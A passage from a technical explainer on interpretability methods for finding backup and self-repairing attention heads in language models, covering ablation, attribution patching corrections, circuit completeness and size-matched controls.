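| Large | Small | Other components take over, or stop opposing the answer |
| Small | Large | Later components need the heads' output, or the ablation disrupted something unrelated |
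| Small | Small | The heads are irrelevant, or they are dormant backups |

The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small have a large direct effect but a small total effect. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, they contributed 2.52 logits, but ablating them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68, which accounts for about half of the recovery. The other 133 heads, which include the copy-suppression heads, supplied slightly more, going from −0.77 to +0.39. It would therefore be badly wrong to attribute all the recovery to the backup heads.

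### Faster estimates for large models

Ablating components one at a time is too slow in large models. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, much as EAP-IG does for connections.

Kramár and colleagues found that these gradient-based estimates can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under strong compensation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 directly and a later layer subtracts 0.9 in response, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the response by 10%, the estimated total effect is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the head looks irrelevant.

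Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, AtP\*, repeats the estimate once for each layer, ignoring any influence that passes through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it ignores the layer that responds, the head's estimate is 1.0 and the head stands out. In Pythia-12B, two of the three neurons that benefited most from this correction had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. Where the gradient poorly predicts how attention weights would change, a second correction recalculates them exactly. Kramár and colleagues also ablate random subsets of the low-ranking components to put an upper limit on the largest effect they are likely to have missed.

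AtP\* is designed to estimate total effects. If other components fully compensate for a head, a perfect estimate of its total effect would be zero.

Edin and colleagues address compensation inside a single head, where blocking attention to one position shifts it to another that holds the same information. The gradient for the attention score at position j is

gradient = sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is the attention weight at a position and g is how much the output would change with that weight. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.5 and a g of 1, while a third has a weight of 0 and a g of 0. The gradient is zero for the first two positions, although together they supply everything the head writes.

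Their method, GIM, flattens the attention weights when it calculates gradients. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for each of the first two positions would be 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08, so neither would look irrelevant any more. GIM also holds normalization fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

On a benchmark of circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of the performance its circuits retain. The best earlier method with results for every task, a version of EAP-IG, averaged 1.56. The two were about equal on a second measure. The attention correction may not be the main reason for the improvement, because in a related test of which input words matter, removing it usually did less harm than removing either of the other corrections. GIM estimates the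 effect of changing all the interacting positions together, which Edin and colleagues note is the wrong quantity if an intervention would change only one. It does not correct for backup heads in later layers.

### Restoring connections as well as corrupting them

Searches for circuits usually corrupt connections and keep those that change the answer, so they can miss paths that do the same job in parallel. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine this with denoising, which restores connections in a corrupted run. They distinguish three ways in which two connections can affect the component that receives them:

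| Relationship | Corrupting one connection | Restoring one connection |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | Little effect | Large effect |
| Both are necessary (AND) | Large effect | Little effect |
| Their effects add up | Partial effect | Partial effect |

The researchers run both searches and classify a connection as part of an either-or path if only the restoring search finds it. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, almost all either-or connections into the same component came from heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are interchangeable. When both connections were necessary, they typically came from heads with different functions.

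On the IOI, greater-than and agreement tasks, removing a circuit found by both interventions did more damage than removing one of the same size found by corruption alone. Repeated searches also agreed more closely. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the average difference between searches shrank by about 22 connections with one search method and 90 with another. However, the circuits found by both interventions reproduced the model's normal behavior no better than those found by corruption alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

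The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the restoring search keeps many more, it will include additive connections that the other search dropped, and these will look like either-or paths. Chen and colleagues make the two circuits equal in size, but they assume that this gives the best match. The method also suits parallel redundancy better than dormant backups, because a fully dormant backup contributes nothing in the undamaged model, so restoring its normal output would have no effect.

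### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues' proof that a dormant backup can look irrelevant uses an invented model in which the support for the answer is

support = [q + (1 − q)a] × w

Here q is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after they are removed, a is 1 while the backup is present and 0 after it is ablated, and w is the full support for the answer. A third, irrelevant head does not appear in the formula.

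When q is 1, the support is w regardless of a, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient, (1 − q)w, is zero. The irrelevant head also has zero ablation effect and zero gradient, and in the proof it has the same activation as the backup. Any score calculated from these three measurements must therefore be the same for both heads. When q is 0, the support is a × w, so ablating the backup removes all of it, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

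The proof covers only measurements of each component on its own, so function tests, or comparisons between a candidate and the primary heads, could still tell a mechanism from its backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name-mover heads across prompts. This ranking identified the backups in the intact model with an AUC of 0.93.

Real backup heads are also not completely dormant. The researchers weakened the name-mover heads in steps of 25% and, at each step, measured how much ablating a backup head lowered the logit difference. The average drop rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is nearly linear, which favors gradual compensation over a switch, although this is again only an average.

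### Looking for effects that grow

Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' own method, ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows once the primary heads are gone:

score of u = E(z_S − z_S∪u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ denotes the logits of the undamaged model, z_u the logits with component u removed, z_S the logits with the primary set S removed, and z_S∪u the logits with both removed. E measures the size of a change in logits as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the undamaged model, so a change that raises every logit equally counts as zero.

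Suppose only two tokens are likely, with equal probability. Ablating a head lowers one token's logit by 0.4 before the primary heads are removed and by 1.2 afterwards. The variances of the logit changes are 0.04 and 0.36, so the score is 0.32. A head whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

On the IOI task, the score identified the eight backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best score based on each head's own measurements in the intact model, an adapted version of AtP\*, reached 0.665. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after removing the name-mover heads. The change in AtP\* between these two conditions reached 0.938. The change in each head's direct effect did slightly better, at 0.971, but it closely resembles the measurement that originally defined the backups.

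Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing any three heads with a similar effect would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they chose the 16 closest to the name-mover heads in depth, harm to the task and size of the change in the logits. With these sets removed, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly below chance. So the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

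The researcher has to know the primary heads already, which is also a weakness. Using only one of the three name-mover heads still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.74. Including too many heads is therefore a more serious mistake than including too few, and it is easy to make in a large model, where a loose function test can select hundreds.

### Removing the backups or stopping their response

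Joint ablation tests whether one group of heads makes up for another. Ablating the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all 11 lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their 11 individual effects. Ablating either group alone therefore misses much of its importance. With all 11 ablated, about half of the logit difference remained, and the model still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts.

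However, a larger joint effect is not enough to identify backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-mover heads along with the eight heads that AtP\* ranked highest, accuracy fell to 18%, even though none of those eight was a documented backup. Removing heads that the model already needs can easily do more damage than removing backups.

Holding responders at their undamaged output, as in the Pythia comparison, is a more specific test. The suspected backups still contribute what they normally do, so any further loss comes from preventing their response:

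loss from holding X = logit difference without S − logit difference without S, with X held

Holding the eight documented backups caused a loss of 0.57 logits. The table compares this loss for the top eight heads from several rankings and shows how well each set completes the circuit. Incompleteness is the difference between how much the whole model loses and how much the circuit loses when the name-mover heads are removed. It was 0.47 for the primary circuit without any backups.

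| Ranking | Documented backups in top eight | Loss from holding them | Incompleteness after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Activity matching the name-mover heads | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| AtP\* in the intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

No single column is enough. Ranking by growth halved the incompleteness, but ranking by the effect after removal reduced it further with a set that included only one documented backup. Holding that set did almost no damage, whereas holding the AtP\* set did more damage than holding the true backups. Some of this difference may reflect real repair by heads outside the documented list, but some may be harm from the holding itself.

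### Other mechanisms and models

The evidence is weaker outside the documented IOI backups. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary head (name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads) with three prompt formats each. They held one remaining head at a time to measure how much repair it carried, then checked whether heads with more growth carried more. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123. It was about +0.20 for name-mover heads and +0.03 for duplicate-token heads. In general, the growth score barely predicts how much repair a particular head carries.

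The researchers also tested eight other models, ranging from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence. They removed each model's four leading induction heads along with ten more that the score selected. In every model, this did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads. The factor averaged 6.70 over model families, compared with 6.86 for AtP\* applied to the intact model. Because the test measures total damage, heads that were important all along count as much as backups. The result therefore shows that the score finds heads that matter for copying, but it doesn't show whether those heads are backups.

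### Controls of the right size

An ablation can do harm simply because it is large or hits a sensitive place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) controls for both in an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which also pass information between positions. Replacing a block's output with its average amounts to adding a set of numbers to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed.

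In the smallest version of the classifier, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while a shuffled version of that ablation lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Removing the block therefore did no more harm than noise of the same size, though a standard analysis would have called it the most important block.

Kousar and Zia took several precautions that would also suit language models. To confirm that the test could detect a difference, they ran it on a different image model, where real and shuffled ablations differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. They averaged over ten shuffles, because a single shuffle had made three blocks in the largest version look important when they were not. They also ran a second control that flipped the signs of the numbers instead of shuffling them, in case shuffling was unusually harmful.

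They also applied the control to joint ablation. Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the individual losses. Shuffling the disturbances in the same way across neighboring blocks, so that they still reinforced each other, lowered it by 7.8 points. Most of the joint damage therefore depended on what the blocks computed. But for three of the four pairs of blocks that interacted most strongly, the shuffled control produced nearly all of the extra damage, so a joint effect larger than the sum of its parts does not by itself show redundancy. Gong and colleagues compared their joint ablation with ablations of random sets of the same number of heads, which may disturb the model much less.

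Comparisons across model sizes also require matching the deficit, as in the Pythia comparison, because the loss measured at the output is what remains after repair. If two models both lose 0.4 logits at the output, but one repairs 80% of the damage and the other repairs 20%, then ablating the heads removed 2.0 logits in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Matching the deficit makes the repair comparable, but the ablated heads may still cause different amounts of indirect damage through other components. Matching also doesn't show that the mechanism is present, since the researcher must already have chosen which heads to ablate.

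### Testing a claim of persistence

To test whether a mechanism in a small model persists in a larger one, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the mechanism in the small model as a series of steps, with a function test for the heads at each step. Fix the tests and thresholds before examining the large model.
2. Check that the undamaged large model does the task, then apply the same tests to all its heads on new prompts. Measure how much of the direct effect on the answer comes from heads that pass the test for the last step.
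3. Test the earlier steps by changing the outputs of each group of heads and measuring how the next group responds. Measuring only the answer would let later compensation hide the link.
4. Ablate the heads for the last step and report the deficit and output harm together. Repeat with a different replacement method and with shuffled disturbances of the same size.
5. If the harm is small, measure what every later component contributes before and after the ablation. Then hold the components that responded at their undamaged output, and separately ablate them along with the primary heads, using matched controls for both.
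6. To compare repair between the models, match their deficits and repeat the comparison at several levels of damage.

A small drop in the logit difference at step 4 would not count against persistence. Persistence would be doubtful if the large model did the task well but the heads that passed the function tests supplied little of the direct effect, while heads with a different function supplied most of it. It would also be doubtful if changing all the heads for one step together no longer affected the next step. If the steps remained the same but one type of head supplied much less of the answer than before, the algorithm would have persisted with a different division of labor.
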